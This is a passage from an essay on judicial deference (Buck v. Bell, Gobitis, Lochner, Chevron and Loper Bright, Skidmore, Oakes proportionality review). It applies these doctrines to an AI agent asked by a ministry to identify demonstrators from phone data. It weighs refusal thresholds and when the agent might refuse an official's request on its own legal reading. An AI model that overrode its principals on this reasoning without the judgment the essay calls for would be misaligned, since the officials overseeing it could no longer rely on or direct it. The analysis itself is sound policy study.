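*Buck v. Bell* (1927) is also on the list. A Virginia law let state institutions sterilise inmates whom officials considered "feeble-minded", and the officials chose a young woman, Carrie Buck, for a test case. The Court upheld the law eight to one. Holmes wrote for the majority that a principle broad enough to support compulsory vaccination also supported compulsory sterilisation. Calabresi says the ruling contributed to some 60,000 sterilisations in the United States, most of which came after it. In 1942 the Court struck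 down an Oklahoma law on sterilising repeat offenders, but it has never overruled *Buck*.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to deference. Holmes wrote of Buck's family that "three generations of imbeciles are enough," which does not sound like a judge reluctantly tolerating a law he disliked. Justices Sutherland, Van Devanter and McReynolds joined him, although they regularly voted to strike down economic regulation and had no general habit of deferring to legislatures.

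Deference mattered more in *Minersville School District v. Gobitis* (1940). A Pennsylvania school board had expelled two Jehovah's Witness children who refused on religious grounds to salute the flag. The Court sided with the board, again by eight votes to one. Frankfurter wrote that judges were no better than school boards at deciding how to teach national loyalty, and that people who disliked the policy should persuade their fellow citizens to change it. Jehovah's Witnesses had little chance of doing that, because they were a small and unpopular group whose members mostly stayed out of politics.

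Mobs attacked Witnesses across the country that summer, and in Kennebunk, Maine, they burned a meeting hall. The American Civil Liberties Union counted nearly 1,500 victims in 44 states during 1940. Some attacks came before the ruling, and many Americans feared traitors while Germany was overrunning France, so the ruling was not the only cause. But the decision left Witness families without legal protection against expulsion, and in 1942 West Virginia made the salute compulsory statewide.

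The Court reversed itself in *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943). Three justices had changed their minds, and two new ones voted with them. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a bill of rights is meant to put certain freedoms beyond the reach of majorities. Frankfurter dissented, still insisting that a judge's own opinion of the policy was irrelevant. After failing for three years to get relief from West Virginia's elected politicians, the Witnesses got it from judges who deferred less.

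### Dred Scott, Lochner and Hammer

In *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857) the Court held that Black Americans could not be citizens of the United States and that Congress had no power to ban slavery in the territories. By the usual count, this was only the second time it had struck down a federal statute. Congress had restricted slavery in some territories since 1789, so the ban would have been very hard to call an obvious mistake. Thayer's rule would not have applied to the citizenship ruling, though, because that ruling did not depend on striking down a statute. Undoing the decision took a civil war and two constitutional amendments. Webb finds that state courts and treatise writers responded to *Dred Scott* by moving towards restraint.

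In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), five justices held that a state law limiting bakers to 60 hours of work a week violated freedom of contract. In dissent, Justice John Marshall Harlan thought the limit was a reasonable regulation, and Holmes objected to judges reading an economic theory into the Constitution. Under the "any mind" test, the four dissents would have been enough for the Court to uphold the law. The Court abandoned this line of decisions in 1937.

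In *Hammer v. Dagenhart* (1918), also decided by five votes to four, the Court struck down a federal law against shipping goods across state lines from factories that employed children under 14. The majority held that Congress could regulate trade between states but not the conditions in which people made the goods. Congress then taxed companies that used child labour, but the Court struck down the tax in 1922. Congress proposed a constitutional amendment in 1924, but too few states ratified it. Congress did not pass a new national law until 1938, and the Court did not overrule *Hammer* until 1941.

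*Hammer* illustrates an important argument for deference. A legislature can repeal a wrongly upheld law at its next session, but if a court wrongly strikes a law down, elected politicians may have to wait until the judges change their minds or retire. Yet repeal would have done nothing for a woman the state had already sterilised, and it does little to protect people the majority dislikes.

### What the famous cases can show

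| Decision | Whose law | Result | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dred Scott (1857) | Congress | Struck down | Constitutional amendments reversed it |
| Lochner (1905) | New York | Struck down | Court abandoned its approach in 1937 |
| Hammer (1918) | Congress | Struck down | Court overruled it in 1941 |
| Buck (1927) | Virginia | Upheld | Court has never overruled it |
| Gobitis (1940) | A school board in Pennsylvania | Upheld | Court overruled it in 1943 |

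These cases are famous because they went badly, so they cannot show how often courts go wrong under either approach. To choose a standard of review sensibly, as with a refusal threshold, one would need some idea of how many laws courts would wrongly strike down and how many they would wrongly uphold. Nobody has those totals. Sanders's figure of 39 laws struck down out of 150 shows how often six state courts intervened, but not how often they were right.

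Judges' own views also make it hard to isolate the effect of a doctrine. Holmes deferred to legislatures when he dissented in *Lochner* and *Hammer* and when he wrote *Buck*. Most people today would say he was right in the first two cases and terribly wrong in the third.

Aggressive review can also harm the powerless. The people who lost most from *Dred Scott* were enslaved, and those who lost most from *Hammer* were children. Congress had passed statutes on behalf of both groups, so deference would have helped them, at least as far as those statutes went. Deference would probably have saved the Civil Rights Act of 1875 too.

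Thayer has a partial defence against the criticisms over *Buck* and *Gobitis*. In both, a federal court reviewed state or local rules, and Thayer said his reasons might not apply to such cases. The table's two decisions on acts of Congress, *Dred Scott* and *Hammer*, both favour his rule. But this defence doesn't cover *Debs v. United States* (1919), which Calabresi also cites. In that case Holmes, writing for a unanimous Court, upheld a ten-year prison sentence under a federal law for the socialist leader Eugene Debs, who had given speeches against the First World War.

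So the cases don't settle the dispute over deference, but they show that courts can make very serious mistakes both by deferring and by refusing to defer. An argument for deference that counts only *Lochner* and *Hammer* therefore fails, as does an argument against it that counts only *Buck* and *Gobitis*.

### Why the rule faded

Thayer's followers won in 1937. Since then, the Supreme Court has upheld most economic legislation if it can find any rational basis for it, while reviewing laws on subjects such as speech and race more strictly. Sanders regards this rational basis test as a descendant of Thayer's rule but thinks that, unlike that rule, it influences outcomes.

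Thayer's wider ambition, a rule for all constitutional cases, did not last. Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge and legal scholar quoted in Snyder (2014), blamed the "exuberant activism" of the Supreme Court under Chief Justice Earl Warren in the 1950s and 1960s. Voting records are consistent with his account. *Was there ever such a thing as judicial self-restraint?* (2012) examined cases on the constitutionality of federal laws from 1937 to 2009 and found that judicial restraint had once existed, but that justices appointed since the 1960s voted according to their ideology. Moyn and Stern are probably too harsh when they call self-restraint no restraint at all in practice, since it seems to have worked for a while among judges who believed in it.

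Sunstein suggests a psychological reason why the rule disappeared. A judge who follows Thayer must uphold laws that seem both unconstitutional and wrong, and hardly anyone can do that consistently. Thayer also gave judges little reason to try, since he mostly described the rule as existing practice rather than defending it.

Sunstein compares restraint to an arms-control agreement. Left-leaning judges may be willing to uphold laws they dislike if right-leaning judges will do the same, but each side gains by breaking the agreement while the other keeps it. The history of the rule's supporters fits this rather well, since people tend to favor restraint when they are losing in court. Webb recounts that progressives relied on Thayer against the Court that resisted the New Deal, conservatives used him against the Warren Court, and some liberals and progressives have returned to him now that the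 Court is conservative.

Posner also thought that even better judges could not fix the rule, because the Constitution's language is so flexible that somebody can nearly always offer a reasonable defence of a statute. Judges who followed Thayer faithfully would therefore have very little constitutional law left to apply. An essay in Law & Liberty accepts this prediction but complains that Posner never explains why that outcome would be bad. It treats restraint as leaving a dispute with the political bodies that have already decided it. Someone who thinks, like Thayer, that people learn to govern themselves by living with their own laws may be glad to see judges do less.

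That reply depends on how well the political process works. It is persuasive for *Hammer*, where Congress had debated child labour and voters could have punished it for the law it passed. It is much weaker for *Debs*, because a government that jails an opposition leader for his speeches is interfering with the process that is supposed to correct its mistakes. The current American approach is a compromise between these positions, but Law & Liberty's essay on moral hazard suggests it may be worse than either extreme. If courts protect a few rights vigorously, citizens may assume that judges are protecting all of them, and stop watching the legislature even in areas where judges defer to it.

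### The ministry's request under the clear-mistake rule

Suppose the interior ministry's emergency decree allows officials to search "data connected with public disorder". The ministry wants an AI agent to use phone-location data to identify everyone who attended the banned demonstration. The agent concludes that the decree probably covers only people suspected of violence. An agent following Thayer's rule would comply anyway, because a reasonable official could read the decree more broadly. It would refuse only if no reasonable reading covered the search, for example if the decree were limited to suspects named in a warrant.

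Thayer's rule depends on whether reasonable people could disagree, while a high refusal threshold depends on how likely the request is to be illegitimate. In practice the two would often give similar results. If the agent thinks there is an 80 percent chance that such a search is illegal, and refuses only above 95 percent, it will comply. If its estimates are accurate, four out of five of the searches it carries out in such cases will be illegal.

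Most of Thayer's reasons for accepting that outcome do not apply to the ministry. He wanted judges to respect the legislature because the constitution had given it the decision and voters could remove it. This request comes from an official, and the public may never hear about it. The demonstrators cannot campaign against a search they don't know about, and repealing the decree will not undo the disclosure of their names. On these points they are closer to Carrie Buck or the Witness children than to the employers who objected to New York's limit on working hours.

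Thayer's worry about careless legislatures also applies to officials who use AI agents, but it can be a reason for or against deference. Officials who rely on an agent to catch illegal requests may stop checking their requests themselves. An extremely deferential agent could cause the same problem if officials took its compliance as a sign that a request was lawful. Its compliance would show only that the request was not obviously unlawful. Cooley's judge could explain this in a written opinion, and for the same reason an agent that complies despite doubts would need to tell the official about them.

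McGinnis's version of the rule suits an AI agent better. Before deciding whether the decree is clear, the agent could quickly read its legislative history, related statutes and any court rulings on it. Some requests that looked doubtful would then turn out to be plainly lawful or unlawful, and the agent would have to defer less often. This reading could clarify the decree's meaning but not the ministry's motive.

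The record therefore gives little support for setting a very high threshold across all official requests. Such a threshold is easiest to justify when an elected body has openly made the decision and can still reverse it, as with the child labour law. It is hard to justify when the harm is permanent or falls on people whom the government would like to silence. Sanders's findings also suggest a check for developers who do adopt a high threshold. The six state courts never mentioned the rule when they struck down laws. If an agent cites the rule whenever it complies but never when it refuses, something else is probably determining its decisions.

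## Chevron deference and its overruling in Loper Bright

Chevron deference required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even if they preferred another. What a statute means is a more routine question than whether it is constitutional, which was the subject of Thayer's rule. *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (Craig, 2025) reports that courts cited Chevron more than 18,000 times in forty years, and cited *Loper Bright*, the decision that ended the doctrine, more than 400 times in six months. Chevron deference is the closest legal parallel to an AI agent accepting an official's account of what the law allows.

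### The 1984 case

Under the Clean Air Act, companies in areas with dirty air needed a permit to build or modify a "major stationary source" of pollution. Congress did not make clear whether a source meant one smokestack or a whole plant. In 1981 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let states treat an entire plant as one source, as if a bubble covered it.

Suppose a factory installs a boiler that emits 50 extra tons a year and cuts 50 tons from another boiler. The company needs a permit if each boiler counts as a source, but not if the whole factory counts as one source, because total emissions have not risen. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, challenged the whole-factory reading, known as the bubble, and won in the appeals court, but the Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984).

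Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for a unanimous Court, analyzed the case in two steps. He first asked whether Congress had directly answered the question. If it had, judges would enforce that answer whatever the agency thought. Stevens found no answer in the text or the legislative history. He then asked whether the EPA's reading was permissible. Congress had wanted both cleaner air and room for economic growth, and the bubble was a reasonable way to pursue both, so the EPA won.

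Stevens argued that Congress had left the gap for the EPA to fill, and that the agency understood a technical subject better than judges did. He also thought weighing clean air against economic growth was a policy choice that should belong to an administration that answers to voters. The EPA had used a narrower definition as recently as 1980, but Stevens did not see this as a reason to deny it deference, because he thought agencies should be free to reconsider.

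The justices do not seem to have realised how important *Chevron* would become. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote "Whew!" on the draft opinion. The legal scholar Thomas Merrill, whose history of the case Stiglitz (2026) cites in *Deference Realities*, thinks Blackmun may have been relieved that deferring spared him further work on a complicated dispute.

### When the doctrine applied

Later decisions required courts to decide first whether Chevron applied at all, a question lawyers call "step zero". In *United States v. Mead Corp.* (2001), customs officials had classified a company's day planners as diaries, which made them subject to a tariff. Forty-six customs offices were issuing 10,000 to 15,000 classification letters a year, with little procedure. The Court found no sign that Congress wanted such letters to have the force of law, so it refused to give them Chevron deference. An agency's reading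 usually qualified only if Congress had authorised the agency to make binding rules or rulings and the agency had used that power, typically after publishing a draft and inviting comments.

The Court also became less willing to defer on questions of great economic or political importance. In 2000 it rejected the Food and Drug Administration's claim that its power over drugs extended to tobacco. In *King v. Burwell* (2015), which concerned health insurance subsidies for millions of people, the justices interpreted the statute themselves, though they agreed with the agency. By 2022, when it decided *West Virginia v. EPA*, the Court required an agency claiming such a power to show that Congress had clearly authorised it. Under this "major questions" doctrine, officials get less benefit of the doubt as the power they claim grows.

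Even when Chevron applied, the outcome depended heavily on whether the judges thought the statute was ambiguous. *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (Barnett and Walker, 2017) studied 1,558 agency readings of statutes that federal appeals courts reviewed from 2003 to 2013. When courts used the two steps, they settled 30 percent of the disputes at step one, and agencies won 39 percent of those. Agencies won 93.8 percent of the disputes that reached step two. A judge who disliked an agency's reading could therefore reject it by finding that the statute was clear.

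### Brand X and agencies that change course

In *National Cable & Telecommunications Association v. Brand X* (2005), the Supreme Court let agencies override some earlier court decisions. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had classified cable internet as an "information service", which it could regulate only lightly. A federal appeals court had already ruled that cable internet was partly a "telecommunications service", which the FCC could regulate much more strictly. The Court held that the earlier ruling would bind the agency only if the judges had found the statute unambiguous. If they had chosen the best of several possible readings, the agency could choose another.

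The FCC later reclassified broadband as a telecommunications service under President Obama, reversed itself under President Trump, and reversed itself again under President Biden. In *Loper Bright*, Justice Neil Gorsuch called such reversals "whiplash" and complained that they most hurt ordinary people, who have no lobbyists or lawyers to warn them. The majority agreed that *Chevron* let agencies change positions as often as they liked.

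Bressman and Stack (2025), in *Regulatory Settlement, Stare Decisis, and Loper Bright*, found 96 decisions between 2004 and 2024 in which the federal appeals court in Washington upheld an agency's reading of a statute at Chevron's step two. They then traced what the agency did with each regulation afterwards. Agencies adopted a wholly inconsistent reading in only three cases, which concerned the FCC's broadband rule, financial reports by certain labour unions, and the debt levels at which a college course no longer counts as preparing students for "gainful employment".

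Agencies amended most of the other rules, but usually in smaller ways, such as postponing a deadline or updating a form. However, Bressman and Stack define a reversal strictly. The Fish and Wildlife Service removed the grey wolf from the endangered list in some states, then in most of the country, and later restored it in most states after a court order. Bressman and Stack do not count this as a reversal because the service never changed its view of what the statute allowed, though that distinction might not matter to a rancher affected by the changes.

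The study also leaves out unchallenged rules and agency rulings in individual cases, a particular concern of Gorsuch's. A few dramatic reversals may be enough to discourage investment in an industry like broadband. Still, neither Gorsuch nor the majority offered evidence that reversals were common, and they were rare among rules that had survived a court challenge.

### The argument in Loper Bright

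*Loper Bright* was a dispute over who pays for observers on herring boats. A federal statute lets the government place observers on fishing boats to collect data and makes certain fleets pay for them. Congress did not include Atlantic herring boats among those fleets, but the National Marine Fisheries Service made them pay too, at an estimated cost of up to $710 a day. Two appeals courts upheld the rule. In June 2024 the Supreme Court set those judgments aside and overruled *Chevron* by six votes to three.

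Chief Justice John Roberts relied mainly on the Administrative Procedure Act, which tells courts to "decide all relevant questions of law" and sets no deferential standard for those questions. He also denied that an ambiguous statute shows that Congress wanted the agency to decide, because legislators may have written carelessly or never thought of the question. Judges regularly look for the best reading of unclear statutes in cases that involve no agency. Roberts saw no reason to think agencies were better at this than judges, and an agency with useful technical knowledge could still explain it to the court.

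He also thought Chevron had proved unworkable. Judges had never agreed on how unclear a statute must be before it counts as ambiguous, and the Supreme Court had kept adding exceptions. It had not itself deferred to an agency under Chevron since 2016.

Justice Elena Kagan replied in dissent that the Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to decide legal questions but does not specify how. In her view, a judge who concludes that Congress left a choice to the agency has decided the legal question. She pointed out that some statutory questions have no purely legal answer, such as how long a chain of amino acids must be to count as a "protein", or whether the grey squirrels of Washington State are a distinct population. Kagan thought Congress would want experts supervised by an elected president to settle such matters. She added that Congress had known about Chevron for forty years without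 abolishing it. She doubted that the new approach would be more predictable, because judges would argue about how much respect an agency deserved instead of whether a statute was ambiguous.

Roberts and Kagan disagree about what remains when the text, context and legislative history leave a statute unclear. Roberts thinks the statute still has a best reading, however hard it is to find. Kagan thinks the remaining choice is often one of policy. Each is more persuasive about some statutes than others. Whether a certain crime counts as an "offense" under an immigration statute looks like a question for lawyers, but whether a squirrel population is "distinct" under the Endangered Species Act is surely a question for biologists.

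The herring fishermen have gained little so far. In July 2025 a trial judge in Rhode Island interpreted the fisheries statute without Chevron deference and still upheld the fee, as the government lawyer Lindsay Clayton explains in the Department of Justice's *Emerging Trends in Civil Litigation* (2026). In the other herring case, the two sides were still negotiating a settlement in May 2026.

### What survived

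Judges may still give an agency's reading of a statute Skidmore weight, which means they respect it only as far as its reasoning persuades them. In *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), workers at a meat-packing plant wanted overtime pay for nights they spent on the premises in case of fire. The official in charge of the wage law had published his views on when waiting counts as work. The Supreme Court held that his views did not bind judges but could guide them, depending on how thoroughly he had considered the question, how good his reasoning was, and whether he had been consistent.

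Congress can also expressly give an agency discretion. A statute may let an agency define a term, fill in the details of a programme, or do whatever is "appropriate". The best reading of such a statute is that the agency has a choice. The court decides the limits of that choice and checks that the agency used it reasonably.

Courts still defer to agencies on facts and policy. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry oil out of a remote part of Utah. The agency that approved it had produced an environmental study of more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court ruled that the study should have covered more fully the drilling and refining that the railway might encourage. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that courts should defer substantially to an agency's decisions about the scope and detail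 of such a study, because these depend on facts and practical judgment. He distinguished these decisions from interpreting the statute, which judges must do independently.

The Court did not reopen decisions that had upheld particular agency actions under *Chevron*. It also left in place a separate doctrine of deference to agencies' readings of their own regulations, which it had narrowed in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019). Under *Kisor*, the regulation must be genuinely ambiguous, and the reading must be the agency's official position, draw on its expertise, and reflect its considered judgment rather than an argument its lawyers devised for a lawsuit.

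The boundary between law and fact is still unsettled. In June 2026, after the government's lawyers conceded an error, the Supreme Court sent back a case about whether judges may defer when an agency applies a statute to undisputed facts (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *American Gas Association v. Department of Energy*). The GW Regulatory Studies Center argues in *Update on VanDerStok “Deference”* that the Court adopted an extremely deferential test in a 2025 case on home-assembled guns, and that government lawyers are trying to extend it to other subjects.

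### Did Chevron help agencies win?

If Chevron made judges accept agency readings that they would otherwise have rejected, agencies should have won more often under it. Barnett and Walker found that appeals courts upheld 71 percent of agency readings overall, 77.4 percent when they applied Chevron and 53.6 percent when they did not. Within the second group, agencies won 56 percent of the time when judges gave Skidmore weight and 38.5 percent when judges gave no deference.

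In an earlier study of the Supreme Court, the legal scholars William Eskridge and Lauren Baer found much smaller differences. Agencies won 76.2 percent of cases under Chevron, 73.5 percent under Skidmore and 66 percent without deference. Barnett and Walker conclude that Chevron probably mattered more in the appeals courts.

The gap may overstate the doctrine's effect, however. Judges decided whether Chevron applied, and some may have found it inapplicable because they already thought the agency was wrong. The study also covers only decisions that cited Chevron, so it misses cases in which judges ignored the doctrine.

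In *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts*, Goodwin and Holm (2026) examined 91 decisions from the first 14 months after *Loper Bright*. They wrote it for the Center for Progressive Reform, a think tank that supports regulation. Agencies won 52 of the cases, or 57 percent, which Goodwin and Holm compare with more than 70 percent in earlier studies. Agencies did best when judges found that Congress had given them discretion, winning 16 of 18 cases. They won only 4 of the 19 in which judges found the statute unambiguous. In another 49 cases, judges looked for the best reading and found no such discretion, and agencies won 27. Of those 49, courts considered the Skidmore factors in 15, and agencies won 8, about the same rate.

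In the Center for Progressive Reform's *The Dawn of the Loper Bright Era*, Goodwin calls the decision "anti-democratic" because it moves power from agencies under an elected president to unelected judges. Ryan Mulvey disagrees in the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026). He argues that Chevron encouraged agencies to exceed their powers, so a lower win rate for agencies may mean that judges are now stopping them. He adds that the judges are enforcing statutes passed by Congress, the most politically accountable branch.

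The percentages can't settle this argument. Agencies would lose more often whether judges began catching unlawful readings or rejecting sound ones, and nobody has an independent list of which readings were right.

It isn't clear that agencies are losing more often than before *Loper Bright*. Clayton, who defends the government in tax cases and was giving her own views, collected 124 appeals court decisions from June 2024 to October 2025, and the courts upheld the agency in 74 of them, or about 60 percent. Excluding mixed results, agencies won 66 percent, compared with 57 percent in a list of Chevron cases from 2020 and 2021. Shaw (2026) reports in *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg ‘Tsunami’* that Clayton said at a January 2026 conference that agency win rates had held steady at around 60 percent.

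| Study | Decisions | Agency wins |
|---|---|---|
| Barnett and Walker | Appeals courts, 2003–2013 | 71% |
| Clayton's comparison group | Appeals courts, 2020–2021, clear results only | 57% |
| Clayton | Appeals courts, 2024–2025, clear results only | 66% |
| Goodwin and Holm | Lower federal courts, first 14 months after *Loper Bright* | 57% |

Depending on the baseline, agencies' success rate fell by about 14 points, stayed the same or rose by 9. These studies also count cases differently. At least five of the government wins in Clayton's sample concerned the same immigration provision, and a case about a minor dispute counts as much as one about a rule that affects a whole industry.

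Stiglitz studied a much longer period, starting with about 500,000 published decisions going back to 1875. He used language models to identify roughly 28,000 that involved an agency's reading of a statute, and to judge whether the agency had won. Law students had labelled hundreds of cases by hand to train and test the system. In the appeals courts, agencies won about 60 percent of the time both before 1937, when judges showed limited deference, and under Chevron.

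Stiglitz then compared decisions from shorter periods before and after 1984, ranging from five to forty years, and in some versions compared each judge with their own earlier record. Almost none of these comparisons showed a clear effect in the appeals courts. All but one ruled out an effect as large as 5 percentage points, which is about how much an agency's chances would typically change if its case moved from one regional appeals court to another. The Supreme Court results are harder to interpret because they were less precise and the justices choose which cases to hear.

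### Why win rates mislead

A steady win rate does not prove that deference had no effect, because agencies may take more risks when they expect judges to defer. Stiglitz illustrates this with a model. An agency chooses how boldly to read a statute, on a scale from 0 to 1, and each judge has a limit beyond which he or she will reject the reading. Suppose the judges' limits are spread evenly along the scale. A reading of boldness $x$ then wins with probability $1-x$. If the agency values a win in proportion to its boldness and gets nothing from a loss, it maximises

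$$x(1-x)$$

The agency therefore chooses 0.5 and wins half its cases. Now suppose that deference makes every judge accept readings that are 0.2 bolder. If the agency did not change its behaviour, it would win 70 percent of its cases. But it now maximises $x(1.2-x)$, so it chooses 0.6 and wins 60 percent. Its win rate rises by 10 percentage points instead of 20.

Challengers also adapt to changes in doctrine. In a hypothetical year, agencies adopt 100 new readings of statutes. Under Chevron, opponents expect to lose, so they sue over only 40, and the agencies win 28. Without Chevron, they sue over 70, and the agencies win 49. The agencies' win rate is 70 percent in both cases, but judges strike down 21 readings without Chevron, compared with 12 under it.

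Both sides do seem to adapt. According to Shaw, a Treasury lawyer told the conference in January 2026 that the department now explains its legal authority at the start of new rules. Dimenstein, Goodson and Szeto tracked all 1,870 major federal rules from 1996 to the end of the first Trump administration. Nearly four-fifths never reached court, but the share that opponents challenged rose from about 17 percent under President Clinton to 28 percent under President Trump. That increase came before *Loper Bright*, so changes in the doctrine explain at most part of it.

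Stiglitz thinks selection is a smaller problem here than in private lawsuits, most of which settle. He assumes that only about a fifth of important agency readings escape challenge, based partly on an old EPA estimate that 80 percent of its rules ended in litigation. The study of major rules suggests that the share is higher, though many of those rules may not have depended on a disputed reading of a statute. Missing cases matter most when their share changes. For the shift towards deference in 1937, Stiglitz calculates that if 25 percent of potential cases were missing before and 40 percent after, the true effect could be anything from a 14-point fall to an 11-point rise.

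He doubts that hidden adaptation explains all his results, because win rates barely moved even in the first few years after each change, when agencies had little time to adjust. He prefers the explanation that judges are busy and lack technical knowledge, so they usually side with the agency under any doctrine, but can find a way to rule against it when they care enough about a case.

Another approach is to compare how courts judged the same rule under both standards. In *Restaurant Law Center*, a trial court relied on Chevron to uphold a Labor Department rule, but an appeals court struck it down after *Loper Bright*, according to the Office of Congressional Workplace Rights' *Loper Bright in Action* (2025). The herring fee, by contrast, survived both standards. So did a tax regulation that Clayton describes, which the government used to deny a reward to a whistleblower whose tip had led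 it to a different tax problem. These comparisons avoid the problem of agencies changing their readings, but they are too few to measure an average effect, and different judges sometimes decided the two rounds.

On this evidence, Chevron changed the outcome of some cases, but probably fewer than its supporters or critics supposed. Its effect on what agencies attempted may have been larger, but nobody has measured that effect well.

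### Three ways to treat an official's reading

Suppose again that the interior ministry reads its emergency decree as covering every demonstrator's phone records, and that the AI agent estimates an 80 percent chance that this reading is wrong and the search illegal. Training the agent to obey the law would not settle what it should do, because someone must still decide whose reading of the law counts.

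An agent that accepts any reasonable reading would run the search, as it would under Thayer's rule. That would be more deference than American courts gave even under Chevron. A message from one official resembles a customs letter more than a regulation issued after public comment, so it would probably have failed at step zero. A court might also have treated the power to identify everyone at a political protest as a major question. Because the ministry is interpreting its own decree, the nearest surviving doctrine is *Kisor*, which requires an official and considered position. The agent could at least ask whether the ministry has published one.

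An agent that gives the reading Skidmore weight would treat the ministry's reasons as evidence. The official's unsupported assertion should hardly change the agent's estimate, since an official would probably make it whether or not it was correct. But if the ministry's lawyers wrote a detailed opinion months before the demonstration, and such an opinion is three times as likely to exist if the broad reading is right, the probability that the search is illegal falls from 80 to 57 percent. If the ministry instead adopted the broad reading the day after the demonstration, and such a switch is twice as likely when the reading is wrong, the probability rises from 80 to 89 percent. An agent that refuses above 75 percent would comply in the first case and refuse in the second. If it refused above 10 percent, because disclosing the names is irreversible, it would refuse in both.

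Courts have treated changes of position similarly. Barnett and Walker found that agencies won 87.6 percent of Chevron cases when their reading was long-standing, and 65.6 percent when it contradicted an earlier one. In a 2025 tax case that Clayton discusses, the government first argued that a statute was silent on a question, then argued after *Loper Bright* that the same statute required the result it wanted. The judges gave the new reading little weight because it was so recent.

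Consistency is especially useful evidence for an AI agent because it is hard to fake. A ministry can now have another AI system write a long, polished legal opinion in minutes, so thoroughness alone no longer shows that anyone considered the question carefully. A dated, public opinion that the ministry has followed in earlier cases, including some where following it was inconvenient, is much better evidence.

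The agent could also ignore the ministry's view and read the law alone, in which case it would conclude that the decree probably doesn't cover the search, and refuse. This protects it from confident officials with weak arguments, but it would miss a good argument if the ministry had one. *Loper Bright* does not go that far, since judges may still learn from an agency's reasoning. Judges also hear from both sides, and a higher court can correct them, while the agent hears only from the official and every copy of it may misread the decree in the same way.

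For questions of law, the best of these approaches is therefore to give the official's reading *Skidmore* weight, provided the agent can check at least some of what the official tells it. The agent has more reason to defer on questions of fact, as the Court did in *Seven County*. Neither kind of deference tests whether the ministry's stated purpose is its real one, which courts handle under a separate presumption.

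Developers can also test these approaches in a way that courts cannot. Stiglitz notes that the ideal study of Chevron would have assigned standards of review to judges at random. A developer can give the same thousand requests to copies of an agent under each of the three approaches and compare the answers to see how the instructions change the agent's behaviour. To see how the instructions change officials' behaviour, the developer would also need to track what officials request, and what they stop requesting, once they know which approach the agent uses.

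## Proportionality review

An official can read the law correctly and still use it too harshly. Suppose the emergency decree really does give the ministry access to every demonstrator's phone records. Courts in many countries would then use proportionality review, a set of four questions, to decide whether the search limits people's rights more than its purpose justifies. In *Proportionality Balancing and Global Constitutionalism*, Stone Sweet and Mathews trace the spread of this review over about fifty years from Germany to the rest of Europe, Canada, New Zealand, South Africa and Israel, and to bodies such as the World Trade Organization.

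### Four questions from German police law

Courts usually take the four questions in this order.

| Question | What the ministry would have to show |
|---|---|
| Proper aim: is the purpose important enough to justify limiting a right? | It wants to catch people who set fires |
| Suitability: does the measure help to achieve that purpose? | Phone data can place suspects near the fires |
| Necessity: would something less intrusive work as well? | Matching only the phones near the fires would miss some of the arsonists |
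| Balance: is the benefit worth the harm to the right? | Catching those arsonists matters more than the privacy of everyone who came |

A search can pass the necessity test even if a much narrower one would work almost as well. Suppose 20,000 people attended the demonstration, and searching all their phones would catch ten arsonists. Searching only the phones near the fires would expose 60 people and catch nine. The full search is arguably necessary, because nothing milder catches the tenth arsonist. A reviewer weighs that one extra arsonist against the ministry's exposure of another 19,940 people only when considering balance.

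The proportionality test began as a limit on the police. *Proportionality in Canadian and German Constitutional Jurisprudence* (Grimm 2007) explains that German courts required police officers to have a lawful purpose, to choose means that suited it, and to use a less intrusive means if one was available. In some cases the courts also weighed the intrusion against the goal. The German Constitutional Court, which opened in 1951, soon applied the same test to statutes, at first without explaining why the constitution required it or how it worked. Because proportionality was first applied to officials who deal directly with citizens, it needs less adaptation for an AI agent that receives a request from a ministry than Thayer's clear-mistake rule, which he designed for legislatures.

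### Oakes and the burden of proof

Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms of 1982 allows only those limits on rights that the state can justify "in a free and democratic society". In *R v. Oakes* (1986), the Supreme Court of Canada turned that phrase into a test. Under a federal drug law, anyone proven to possess narcotics had to prove that he did not intend to sell them, or he was guilty of trafficking and could go to prison for life. A jury that thought it 55 percent likely that he was a dealer would have had to convict him despite its doubts. The Court held that this rule limited his right to the presumption of innocence.

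From that point the government had to justify the limit. Chief Justice Brian Dickson set the standard at the balance of probabilities because he thought proof beyond reasonable doubt was too strict for questions such as what is reasonable in a democracy. But he wanted judges to apply it rigorously. They would normally need persuasive evidence, and they would need to know what alternatives the legislators had.

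Dickson readily accepted that reducing drug trafficking was an important aim, but the law failed at the next step because possessing a tiny amount of a drug does not suggest that a person sells it. He therefore did not need to consider necessity or balance. All seven judges voted against the government, according to the Supreme Court of Canada's docket for *Her Majesty the Queen v. David Edwin Oakes*.

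Canadian courts have since made suitability easier to prove. The Department of Justice Canada's *Section 1*, a guide to the case law, explains that the government need only show it is reasonable to suppose the measure may help. Since 1994, a legal presumption has been able to pass this step even if the presumed fact does not follow from the proven one. The law in *Oakes* made it easier to convict dealers, so today it would probably pass the suitability step, which it failed in 1986, but fail a later one.

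The government still bears the burden of proof. It should produce evidence of why it rejected milder measures that were equally effective, although judges do not expect it to have found the mildest one possible. It must also defend the purpose it had when it acted, not one it thought of later. The department therefore advises officials to document their reasons while developing a policy. If they do, the burden of proof also improves decisions that never reach a court.

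The *Oakes* approach is nearly the reverse of Thayer's. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a limit on a right is justified. Reasonable people could evidently disagree, so Thayer's judge would uphold the law, while a judge following *Oakes* would strike it down. But under *Oakes* the state has to justify itself only after someone has shown that it limited a right, so an AI agent that followed *Oakes* would not ask a ministry to justify reformatting tax letters.

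### Bank Mellat

In October 2009 the UK Treasury ordered Britain's whole financial sector to stop dealing with Bank Mellat, a large Iranian commercial bank, because of its alleged connection with a nuclear weapons programme. The order was meant to hinder that programme. Two lower courts rejected the bank's challenge, but in *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013) the UK Supreme Court set the order aside by five votes to four, even though that was its aim.

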